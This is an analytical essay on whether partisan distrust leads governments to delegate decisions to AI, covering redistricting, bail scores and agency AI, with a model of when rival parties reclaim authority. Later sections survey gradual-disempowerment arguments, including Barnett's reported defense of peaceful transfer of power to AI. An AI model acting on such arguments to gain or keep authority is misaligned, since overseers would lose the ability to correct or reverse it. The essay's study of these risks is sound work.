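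No American state has let an algorithm make the final choice of a district map. One difficulty is that a procedure can ignore party and still favor one. Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden showed this in *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013) with computer-drawn maps of Florida, where the 2000 presidential election was nearly tied. Republicans had a majority in well over half of the compact districts drawn without political data, because Democrats were concentrated in cities. Both parties can run such a program before voting on whether to adopt it, so the party that would lose seats has reason to refuse.

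Distrust of politicians led voters in Arizona, California, Colorado and Michigan to take redistricting away from legislators, but they gave it to commissions of people. Computers produce evidence for human decision-makers. In 2018, for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down a congressional map after the political scientist Jowei Chen showed that none of 1,000 computer-simulated maps favored Republicans as much. In this case, polarization increased the demand for neutral decision-makers, but AI remained an adviser.

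Even that delegation can be reversed when rivalry gets worse. After Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts in 2025 to gain seats, Californians voted by almost two to one to replace their commission's map, until after the 2030 census, with one that favors Democrats. The commission had done nothing wrong, but its neutrality now put Democrats at a disadvantage because Republicans weren't showing the same restraint. The truce in de Figueiredo's model breaks down in the same way.

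### Have rival parties ever agreed to let an algorithm decide?

The clearest evidence for link 3 would be an agreement between rivals to give an AI system the final say over something they were fighting about. There seems to be no documented case of this, although a local agreement could easily have gone unnoticed. Two older cases come close, but both use formulas much simpler than modern AI.

Mexico's electoral authority has used an optimization program to draw federal districts since the 1990s. The program searches for a map that scores well on criteria such as equal population and compactness. The parties can then propose changes, which the authority compares with the original using the same scoring. The computer therefore decides, subject to approval by human officials. Partisan distrust was at least part of the reason for this system. One party had governed Mexico since 1929, and its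 rivals had negotiated reforms that took elections out of the government's control. Mexico delegated power mainly to the independent electoral authority, and the program helped the authority convince the parties that it was being fair.

The other case is the division of seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. Congress used to pass a new law after each census, but in the 1920s it couldn't agree on one. A 1929 law made the process automatic if Congress failed to act, and a 1941 law fixed the formula still in use. Every state receives one seat. Each further seat goes to the state whose population divided by √(n(n + 1)) is highest, where n is the number of seats it already has. Nobody reviews the individual results, and the formula has lasted 85 years.

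Deadlock made an automatic rule attractive, which looks like Callander and Krehbiel's argument in practice, but the choice of formula was itself partisan. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young describe in *Fair Representation* (1982) how the 1941 version moved one seat from Michigan to safely Democratic Arkansas and passed with Democratic votes against Republican opposition. Republicans later accepted it. They could check the arithmetic by hand and knew the formula would not change between elections, neither of which is true of an AI system that a governor can update.

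### Risk scores in bail hearings

Governments have also partly handed bail decisions to algorithms, and in New Jersey both parties supported the change. In 2014 the Republican governor, Chris Christie, and a Democratic legislature agreed to replace most cash bail. Since 2017 courts there have used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court. Judges see the scores but still make the decision themselves.

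The parties adopted the scores mainly because people were in jail for being poor, not to protect themselves from each other. A 2013 study had found that 12% of the state's jail population was there because they couldn't pay bail of $2,500 or less. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by more than 40% between 2015 and 2018, but much of that must be due to the near-abolition of cash bail, so the drop doesn't measure the algorithm's effect.

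An advisory score can have little authority even when the law requires judges to consider it. Kentucky passed such a law in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people they released, and that this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

A 2018 California law would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, and officials would have released most people with low scores before they saw a judge. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. The vote doesn't measure opinion of the algorithm alone, because some people wanted to keep cash bail while others worried that the scores would discriminate. It is still one of the few times a large electorate has voted on an actual transfer of authority to an algorithm.

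### AI in American agencies

The most ambitious American plans have come from the executive branch. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Schneier and Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk had unofficially led. DOGE planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Repealing a rule normally requires public notice and reasons that can survive in court, so the tool's choices could not take effect by themselves, but an official who has to approve 100,000 repeals can't study many of them.

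Schneier and Sanders mention similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, and consider all of them openly ideological. One senator who supports the idea called AI "a force for deregulation". In these cases, AI serves people who have already decided what they want. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI could instead revise laws in a nonpartisan way, by removing duplicate or obsolete provisions, as people have done in Ireland.

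Virginia's plan shows how an executive can bypass a hostile legislature. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican governor facing Democratic majorities in both chambers, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025. Epstein and O'Halloran's work suggests that those Democrats would not have voted to give him such a tool, but he didn't need their approval because reviewing regulations was already part of the executive's job.

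Other agencies have used AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, mainly to produce them faster. Staff would still review the drafts, so Gemini's role would formally be advisory, but whoever writes the first draft of a technical rule settles many details that reviewers will never question.

AI has also begun to influence individual claims. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to check whether certain treatments are justified before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must approve any refusal. The government's stated aim is to reduce waste, and the companies receive a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse treatments. Nothing about the program suggests that Republicans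 or Democrats wanted to use AI because they distrusted each other.

### Distrust compared with other motives

The table compares partisan distrust with the reasons people gave for each transfer of authority. The second column shows the most authority each system has actually had.

| Case | Highest authority so far | Main reason offered | Role of partisan distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella in Albania | Advice, as far as is known | Corruption | Turned the opposition against it |
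| AI candidates | None | Impartiality and competence | No sign of it |
| American districts | Evidence for courts and commissions | Partisan distrust | Strong, but voters chose human commissions |
| Mexican districts | Decides with human approval | Fair elections after long one-party rule | Probably important |
| Bail scores in New Jersey | Advice | Fairness to poor defendants | No sign of it |
| AI review of regulations | Advice, with weak review likely | Speed and deregulation | Possibly distrust of civil servants |
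| Medicare claims | Decides refusals with human approval | Cost | No sign of it |

Distrust matters most in the two redistricting cases, where the machine is a transparent procedure and the decision directly affects who wins power. In the other cases, cost and speed explain more. They give a government a reason to adopt AI whichever party is in office, and the officials who can decide to adopt it also benefit from it.

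Stated reasons can be misleading. Few politicians would say they wanted a machine because they despised the other party, and words like "corruption" and "favoritism" can include favors to a rival's friends. Sidhu and colleagues showed members of the public in 16 countries eight reasons for using algorithms in government. People on the right tended to support reasons based on efficiency, such as better use of public money, while people on the left tended to support reasons based on fairness, such as preventing officials' biases from influencing decisions.

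The average respondent accepted 4.44 of the eight reasons, and the share who accepted most of them ranged from 44% in France to 67% in Italy. Two parties could therefore support the same system for different reasons, without either fearing the other. People with populist attitudes, who tend to distrust those in power, were less supportive of the fairness reasons. If distrust of officials were a strong motive for wanting algorithms, they should have been more supportive.

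The wish to avoid blame is harder to observe than distrust but may matter more. Kent Weaver, in *Automatic Government* (1988), studied laws that tie benefits to inflation and argued that politicians sometimes give up control over a decision because making it would lose them votes. Handing a decision to an algorithm also protects them from blame, at least for a while. When the British government canceled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, it used an algorithm to help set students' grades. It abandoned the results within days of a public outcry, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". Polarization could strengthen this motive, since opponents will attack whatever a minister decides, but none of these cases shows that it has.

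The last motive, concentrating power, may be where partisan distrust leads governments to use AI. A president who believes that career civil servants sympathize with the other party has a reason to replace their judgment with a system that follows instructions. That would satisfy both conditions for link 3, because an official would be handing work to AI out of distrust of political opponents. But the election's winners would be the ones acting on distrust, and they would want AI because it was obedient. Schneier and Sanders see DOGE's vision of AI in government as more about consolidating power than benefiting the public. It isn't yet clear how much of the administration's interest in AI comes from distrust of civil servants and how much from wanting fewer rules and a smaller payroll.

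## Would this speed the human loss of control?

Humans lose control when they can no longer correct or reverse the decisions of AI systems. An AI that only ranks tax returns, in an office full of experienced auditors, is easy to switch off. If partisan distrust led people to give AI more authority than this, the danger would depend on whether they could take it back (link 4).

Delegating authority to AI does not by itself cause humans to lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which authority moves to AI, people's influence erodes, and finally they lose every realistic way of restoring it. Disempowerment becomes permanent only at the last step. Until then, people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

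### Why states look after their citizens

The fullest account of how this could happen without any AI seizing power comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They cover the economy, culture and the state. Their argument about the state has four steps:

1. States need their citizens. They need people to pay taxes, work in the economy and the civil service, serve in the army and police, and mostly obey the law without force.
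2. That need gives states a reason to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that it helped to make governments more responsive. A country that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers may extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who follow orders.
3. AI could remove the need. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an order, and AI that drafts and interprets laws would leave fewer officials with discretion.
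4. The state would then have less reason to listen. Elections could continue, but ignoring voters would cost a government less, and protests would threaten it less.

The closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. This evidence is suggestive at best. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its people's taxes and labor, and AI might remove both needs at once.

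In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls and public services improve, but citizens have little influence over how the state governs them. In the more severe one, citizens struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

Replacing tax auditors with AI would contribute only slightly to the human loss of control. The state would still need taxpayers, but it would have fewer officials who could refuse an improper order, such as an instruction to audit one party's donors. This hardly matters in a single office, but it would matter if police forces, courts and benefit offices made the same change.

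### A fourth reason for states to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for states to adopt AI. The first is geopolitical competition, since a country that relies on humans for defense or economic planning could fall behind one that doesn't. The second is administrative efficiency, because AI systems can work around the clock and may cost less than officials. The third is greater control, because AI systems, if rulers can control them, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority on principle.

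Partisan distrust would be a fourth, and adding it to their list extends their argument. The other three appeal to the people who run states, while this one would come from citizens, mainly those whose party is out of office.

The difference matters because Kulveit and colleagues count voting among the ways people keep the state working for them. A voter who asks for an AI in order to keep out the other party is using the vote to make the state less dependent on people, and that dependence also protects citizens.

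The third and fourth incentives overlap when a president distrusts the civil service, because the president then wants AI for the control it gives, and control is already on the list of incentives. The extension adds something new only where voters want a machine that neither party controls, and real cases are hard to find.

Polarization and delegation could also reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up cultural evolution and produce more polarizing political narratives, faster than people learn to resist them. Greater hostility might then increase the demand for neutral machines. This is speculation, and the claim that AI would increase polarization could easily be wrong. In one of the persuasion experiments by Lu and colleagues, people felt less hostile toward the other side after reading arguments they thought came from AI.

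### When both parties must agree to take authority back

The tax-audit model can show how inaccurate a machine would have to become before the rival parties took its authority away. With even odds, both parties do better under the machine as long as its error variance, s², is below d², the squared distance from the center to either party's ideal.

The same condition applies in reverse, so if both parties must consent, they will reclaim the decision only when s² exceeds d². Doubling the distance between the parties quadruples the error variance they will tolerate, from 1 at d = 1 to 4 at d = 2.

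Suppose the machine starts with an error variance of 0.5 and gets worse because nobody updates it as tax law changes. Parties at d = 1 would take the decision back once the variance had doubled, while parties at d = 2 would wait until it had grown eightfold.

The parties' expectations about elections also matter. The table applies the model's condition to each side separately. In the last row, h is the fixed loss each side suffers whenever its opponents govern, because it dislikes them.

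| Distance and expectations | Both accept the machine if s² is below | Both take authority back if s² is above |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1, even odds | 1 | 1 |
| d = 2, even odds | 4 | 4 |
| d = 2, one side expects to win 62.5% of elections | 2 | 6 |
| d = 2, each side expects to win only 25% | 8 | 8 |
| d = 2, each side expects to win 75% | 0 | 0 |
| d = 1, even odds, dislike of h = 4 | 3 | 3 |

Pessimism about winning elections keeps the machine in place. Two parties that both fear losing most elections will tolerate a very bad machine, while two overconfident parties would both take authority back even from one that made hardly any mistakes. Dislike between the parties has an effect similar to distance between their policies. In the last row, it triples the error variance that two parties with fairly close policies will accept.

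The third row, where one side expects to win more often, is the most worrying. The parties adopt the machine only if its error variance is below 2, but they both agree to remove it only if the variance is above 6. Suppose they adopt it and its error variance later rises to 5. Each side now loses 9 per term. Under party rule, the stronger side would lose 6 and the weaker side 10, so the weaker side vetoes the change. The machine stays even though the two sides together lose 18 under it and would lose 16 under party rule.

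These figures assume that a human office is ready to take over. If rebuilding one added 3 to each side's loss per term, parties at d = 2 with even odds would keep the machine until its error variance passed 7. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that rebuilding could become prohibitively expensive. In Sahoo's account, institutions that keep responding to crises lose their long-term planners and analysts, and rebuilding that expertise must then compete for funding with AI systems that already do the work.

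In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. Those numbers are based on assumptions about a speculative future rather than on observed institutions, so they are no use as a forecast. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, because an office that hasn't trained an auditor for ten years can't hire two hundred experienced ones in a month.

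### When one party can act alone

Most governments don't need the opposition's consent to change how a tax office works. If the governing party can cancel the arrangement, then in the model it can replace the machine's compromise with its own policy for the rest of its term at no loss. It might still choose not to, because canceling would bring back alternating party rule.

Whether the governing party should keep the machine depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose d = 2 and s² = 2, each party has an even chance of winning each later election, and a cancelled machine never comes back. The governing party should then keep the machine only if it gives each future term at least 75% of the weight of the term before. At d = 3 the threshold falls to about 61%, so distance helps protect the machine here too, provided politicians are patient. A president in a final term, or a governor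 who expects to lose the next election, may not be patient.

Loss of control would be much less likely if governments could easily take back the authority they delegate to AI. But voters who want AI as protection against the other party would then lose most of their reason for wanting it, because the other party could cancel the delegation once in power, when those voters need protection most. They therefore have reason to ask for a transfer that is hard to reverse. This is the main way partisan distrust could be more dangerous than a wish to save money, since a government that adopts AI to cut costs has no reason to stop its successor from reversing the decision.

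### The Federal Reserve as a test

The recent fight over the Federal Reserve shows how well authority delegated by political rivals holds up against a determined incumbent. In early 2026, according to The Argument's *The price of expertise*, Jerome Powell said the Trump administration was threatening him with a criminal indictment because he would not set interest rates as the president wished.

President Trump had also tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Biden had nominated. Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that no president had removed a Fed official since the bank's creation in 1913. Trump accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies. She says the case was about her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates, as Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for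 now*.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and ruled that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, even where federal law requires a reason. It made one exception, for the Fed. Sherman notes that the ruling's logic extends to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Terry Moe's examples of an agency protected from later governments. Moe had counted on the difficulty of repealing a law to preserve such protections, but the Court could remove them without a repeal.

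The Fed's own protection narrowly held when the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Governor Cook keep her seat, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026). The court found that Trump had not given her the protections she was entitled to (ABC News, *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member*, 2026), so a president who followed the right procedure might succeed in removing a governor. In *Key questions for Fed still unanswered after Cook decision*, Campbell (2026) expects the deeper questions about the Fed to stay open for years, perhaps for good.

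Trump soon tried again. In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook and scheduled a White House hearing for 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). Cook's lawyer answered that she had "no legal obligation" to appear, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Cook jointly asked a judge on 6 November to put their lawsuit on hold. The Supreme Court's reprieve for the Fed's independence does seem "fragile", as Law360's *High Court Gives Fed Independence A 'Fragile' Reprieve* describes it.

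The episode fits the model's prediction that delegation is fragile when one governing party can end it. It is less clear that party hostility was the motive. Trump had appointed Powell, so the pressure on him looks more like a wish to control interest rates than distrust of the other party.

An audit AI would probably be even easier to capture than the Fed. Cook could go to court to defend her job, but a governor could change an AI system's instructions without firing anyone. Investors also watch the Fed. According to The Argument, the price of gold shot up after Powell's statement, while few people trade on the independence of a state tax office.

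But Trump was trying to control the Fed, not close it. A governor who inherited an audit AI might likewise keep the system and change whom it favors. The system would no longer be neutral, and the auditors it had replaced would not come back. Humans would still be in control, but only a small group from one party.

Public anger could also lead people to take authority back from AI. The Argument cites work by the political economists Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer, who argue that delegation to experts creates support for populists because voters resent experts both for overruling them and for making mistakes. Voters could have the same complaints about an AI that set policy, and might support a politician who promised to switch it off.

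### Why people feel they are losing control

The UK experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* suggests how that resentment might start. Some of its texts described human officials at work. Of the four versions about AI, one mentioned only clear benefits, and the others each added a paragraph about one risk:

- **Dependency:** officials lose the skills to do the work themselves, so the government can't easily go back.
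- **Contestability:** people may be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively.
- **Assessability:** outsiders can't see how the AI reaches its decisions.

Reading only about the benefits of AI in government raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made them feel less in control, by 0.36 points. So even a favorable description of AI could lead the same people to trust the government more while feeling that they had less say in it.

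The warnings had a much larger effect. The feeling of losing control averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials and 5.43 among those who read the warning about dependency. The share scoring above the midpoint of the scale rose from 45% to 82%. The other two warnings had nearly the same effect, and all three lowered trust in government below its level in the group that read about human officials. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

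Subtracting the 0.36 points that came with the benefits alone leaves about 0.93 points for the dependency warning, or more than two-thirds of the total. That may overstate people's concern about AI in particular, because the text about human officials had no matching warning, and a warning about officials who ignore appeals might also have made people feel powerless. The experiment didn't mention parties, so it can't show whether someone who feared a hostile auditor would accept these risks.

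*Artificial Intelligence in Government* calls the wider danger "failure by success". An AI system that works well at first wins trust, so governments use it more widely and let human skills decline. The public notices the risks later, when going back has become difficult. The experiment supports the claim about public reactions, but it doesn't show whether a government could go back.

### Trust where nobody can check

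A related worry is that AI decisions will seem most legitimate where they are hardest to check. Almost anyone can form an opinion on whether an asylum system is too generous, but a machine that sets interest rates could keep its reputation for neutrality for a long time, even if it had a political lean or made a growing number of mistakes. If people delegate to machines that seem neutral, they will do so most readily where such problems could go unnoticed longest.

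This would weaken the safeguard in the model. Rival parties are supposed to take authority back when the machine's error variance passes a limit, but they can do that only if they know the error variance. Where nobody can judge the results, the error variance could pass the limit without either party finding out.

The UK experiment supports half of this argument. Trust rose when people read only about an AI's benefits, although nothing suggested that the system was easier to check. But trust fell when they read that outsiders couldn't see how the AI worked. People evidently don't find opacity reassuring, and the paradox depends on their not thinking about it. In a polarized country, a party that dislikes the AI's decisions has a strong reason to draw attention to its opacity.

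Experts may find checking difficult too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions in government could become too complex for people to review properly, and that any review might itself rely on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to evaluate, monitor and interrupt it. They argue that a system can be hard to control without outperforming humans at everything, if it operates on a large enough scale or makes important decisions. But there is no agreed way to measure either what AI can do or how well people can oversee it, so the idea can't show whether oversight of current systems is adequate. A system that only ranks tax returns should be easier to check than most, provided the tax office still employs auditors who can redo a sample by hand.

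### Could handing over power be safe, or even good?

Some researchers think gradual disempowerment is the wrong thing to worry about. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of it depend on one of two better-known dangers. Either AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its users didn't intend, or a small group of people ends up with most of the power. Davidson, who calls these notes "very rough", guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

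The reasoning behind it is stronger than the number. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Honest AI would warn them if they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost.

That may be right about presidents and chief executives, but it doesn't help the tax-audit voter. Davidson accepts that states could stop serving most citizens once they no longer need those citizens' labor. If a few dozen people control the machines in a democracy, voters have still lost the kind of control they care about. Davidson would call this concentration of power rather than loss of control, which seems fair, but polarization could contribute to it either way.

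Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and refusing to give control to a well-aligned and more capable AI could be a serious mistake. But partisan distrust is a poor way to find such an AI. A voter who chooses an AI because it isn't a Republican has learned nothing about whether its aims are good. In the tax-audit model, the further apart the parties are, the more harm both will accept from an AI's own aims.

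Davidson's third point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better as it develops, have AI to help them, and have more reason to act. In the tax office example, this assumes the rivals would respond promptly. The model suggests that polarized parties would respond late, and that the weaker one might refuse to respond at all.

Davidson also sketches the most plausible case against this optimism, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete and people come to believe whatever justifies the systems that benefit them. They treat warnings as attacks on their status and prefer AI that plays down the danger. Party loyalty would fit easily into this scenario, though Davidson doesn't include it. If warnings about an audit AI came mostly from Democrats, many Republicans would probably dismiss them without looking at the evidence.

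Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, goes further and defends some transfers of power even if humans lose influence permanently. He objects to violent disempowerment, in which AI takes power by force, but thinks peaceful disempowerment, in which people hand over power through legal and economic processes, is probably good, or at least neutral. Aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution, for example, but their lives didn't necessarily get worse, and most other people gained. He also thinks AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight.

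On this view, laws could protect humans from more powerful AI much as they protect one person from everybody else. But laws protect a weak individual partly because many people with power want the laws to hold. If AI did the policing and judging, humans would depend on the AI, or on whoever controlled it, to keep enforcing their rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this dependence.

Barnett's defense also relies on the transfer being voluntary, which is harder to establish for an electorate than for one person. The tax-audit voter chooses the AI, but only to avoid a feared opponent. Other voters may have voted against it, and people born later had no vote. Their acceptance of the decision would be some evidence of consent if they could reverse it, but otherwise the transfer was voluntary only for the people who chose it.

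### Competition may matter more than polarization

Cost and rivalry between countries might lead people to give AI so much authority that partisan distrust makes little difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to hand over power voluntarily even if AI does exactly what its users want, because companies and governments that insist on supervising AI will be slower than rivals that let it act by itself, and will lose to them.

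The economist Tyler Cowen has replied to Kulveit and colleagues, and Mowshowitz thinks Cowen assumes that humans will control AI systems because they will own them. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will choose to make their systems autonomous. Ownership wouldn't guarantee control of the tax office either, because the state could own every part of the audit AI and still be unable to replace it.

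If Mowshowitz is right, polarization might add little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cost and competition would lead governments to hand 60 of 100 kinds of decision to AI over ten years, and that partisan distrust alone would lead them to hand over 10. If the two sets are independent, about six of those 10 would have gone to AI anyway, so polarization would add only about four.

Those four could matter more than one would expect from so few. Companies and armies face fierce competition, but a state tax office doesn't close because another state's office is faster. Humans could keep deciding whom to audit, release or investigate for a long time if efficiency were the only reason to hand those decisions to AI.

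Partisan distrust also pushes toward giving AI more authority. A government that wants to save money can get much of the benefit from an AI that picks tax returns to audit and leaves approval to an official. A Democrat who fears a Republican auditor gains little from that arrangement, because the auditor could approve the audits of Democrats and reject the rest. Partisan distrust may be the only reason for using AI in government that is also a direct argument for removing the human who supervises it.

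### Polarization can also keep AI out

Hostile parties have reason to block each other's use of AI in government. Congress gives less discretion to presidents from the other party, and Albania's opposition went to court over an AI minister that apparently had no power. If each party expects to lose control of a public AI to its opponents, both may prefer to leave the work with human officials, regardless of the drawbacks.

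The same hostility can block rules that would keep AI under control. Most Democrats and most Republicans want humans to stay in charge, but their representatives would have to agree on a law, and each side may suspect the other of writing one that favors its own allies. The legislature could therefore fail to limit an AI that neither party likes.

The effect of gridlock therefore depends on whether AI can take over a decision without a new law. Polarization helps to keep humans in charge where a new law is needed, as with California's plan to release defendants on the basis of risk scores, but it helps to keep AI in place once an agency has adopted it under existing powers. Virginia's governor needed no new law to have AI review the state's regulations, and most of the federal government's AI projects seem not to have needed one either. The Supreme Court's June ruling made it even easier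 for presidents to act alone, because they can now fire the leaders of agencies that might have refused to go along. In the United States, then, polarization may speed up the transfer of authority more by paralyzing Congress than by making people want AI to decide.

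## What would weaken the dynamic or make delegation safer?

Dislike of opponents leads to a lasting transfer of authority only if all four links hold, so breaking any one would prevent it. Governments, companies and campaigners could try to reduce hostility (link 1), tell voters more about AI (link 2), settle disputes without handing them to AI (link 3), or keep delegated authority easy to correct (link 4). Some of these measures would discourage delegation and others would only make it less risky, and the two aims sometimes conflict.

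### Reducing hostility

Contact between opposing groups often reduces prejudice, but most partisans avoid it. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, tested whether an AI could stand in for the opponent. They offered 608 American partisans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of reflecting on their own death, and adjusted the length of that period until each person found the two equally unpleasant. Participants had to go through with the last option they picked, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average, people who expected to talk to a real member of the other party found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflection, compared with 5.06 minutes for those who expected an AI playing a typical member.

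This is itself a case of partisans preferring AI to an opponent, though only for conversation. The experiment didn't include a co-partisan, so part of the difference may come from the awkwardness of talking to any stranger.

The conversations did warm people's feelings toward the other party. Democrats who spent ten minutes asking an AI "Republican" about environmental policy then rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100, while Democrats who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs rated them 17.0. For comparison, Americans' average rating of the other party fell by 22 to 27 points between 1978 and 2024, depending on how the survey was done. In another experiment, 67% of people who had talked with an AI opponent then chose to talk with a real opponent rather than spend three minutes thinking about death, compared with 61% of a control group.

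Among 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation initially raised ratings of warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 points, but a week later the increase was only about one point and not statistically significant. A rank-based analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. Lira Luttges and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would have a longer-lasting effect.

The AI seems to have worked mainly by correcting Democrats' mistaken beliefs about Republicans. Democrats thought Republicans cared much less about buying green products than they do. The AI Republican was more extreme than real Republicans, but less extreme than Democrats had imagined. In the tax-audit model, such conversations could reduce h, the loss from dislike, and correct an exaggerated idea of d, the distance between the parties, but they can't shrink a real policy gap.

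In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American partisans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a co-partisan or an out-partisan and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with hearing a co-partisan agree, hearing an out-partisan agree lowered the polarization score by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5, mostly because people felt warmer toward the other party. Hearing a co-partisan disagree lowered it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled toward their own party. Cooling toward one's own party might not weaken link 1, since a Democrat who thinks less of Democrats still has as much reason to fear a Republican auditor.

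Participants found both of these conversations less satisfying than hearing a co-partisan agree, so few people would probably seek them out. When Kim and colleagues asked again at least four weeks later, the effects on affective polarization had disappeared. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that talking with an AI partner did not generally reduce affective polarization more than a task without one.

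These experiments measured feelings toward the other party, so they can't show whether a Democrat who felt warmer toward Republicans would trust a Republican official or lose interest in delegating authority to AI. Even if warmer feelings did have that effect, they would have to last until the next vote.

### Informing voters about AI

Link 2 depends on how AI compares with the opponent, and people may know little about AI. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether information or experience changes their views. The researchers recruited American workers through Mechanical Turk and surveyed them three times; 1,502 completed the last survey.

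1. Workers said whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human for public decisions, such as where to send police patrols and whom to release on parole.
2. Either an algorithm or a member of the hiring team then gave them the job they wanted, which paid $3, or a less attractive one for $1.
3. Both jobs turned out to be the same work, rating the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers read mostly positive comments about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and the rest read about fashion.
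4. Several days later, what looked like a different employer asked about algorithms in government again.

Having an algorithm as a boss made no difference to workers' views on AI in government, even when it had denied them the better job. Their lower satisfaction and effort show that they noticed it. The comments did change people's views, including those of skeptics who read about AI's benefits.

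The change was largest for decisions that resemble tax audits. In decisions about where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, positive comments raised support for the algorithm by 12 percentage points and negative ones lowered it by 8. Support for using the algorithm in parole decisions hardly changed.

Information can therefore increase support for delegation as easily as reduce it. At best, it makes support depend more on what AI can do and less on who holds office. The comments that workers found most convincing offer slight evidence of this. Of those who read positive comments, 26% picked one about AI's accuracy, while only 7% picked one that contrasted AI's consistency with human emotion and fatigue. None of the comments mentioned a human from the other party, though, and one that did might have been more persuasive.

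The experiment also took place before AI became a partisan issue. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans held similar views on algorithms in government. People who now associate AI with one party may be less open to new facts about it.

The finding that experience had no effect matters for link 4. If people don't connect their own treatment by an algorithm with public policy, bad experiences with an audit AI may not create pressure to remove it. Publicity might create that pressure. In the Netherlands, authorities using a biased algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and the outcry led the government to resign in 2021.

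### Mediation instead of delegation

Opponents who can agree on a policy have less need for a neutral machine to choose one. AI might help them to agree while leaving the decision to them, which would give governments an alternative to delegation at link 3. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it works like this:

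1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions like votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the most promising drafts.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
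5. The system revises the statement to take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

In 75 groups, the researchers also made one member a mediator and promised a bonus for statements that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The margin was narrow and the human mediators were not professionals, although the machine took only seconds.

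The groups also became less divided. The margin between the majority and the minority (60 points if 80% support a proposal and 20% oppose it) grew by about eight points on average. It didn't grow when people only read each other's opinions. The machine's statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

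The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. But opinions on Brexit didn't change. That is discouraging, because people are most likely to want a neutral machine for disputes as entrenched as Brexit.

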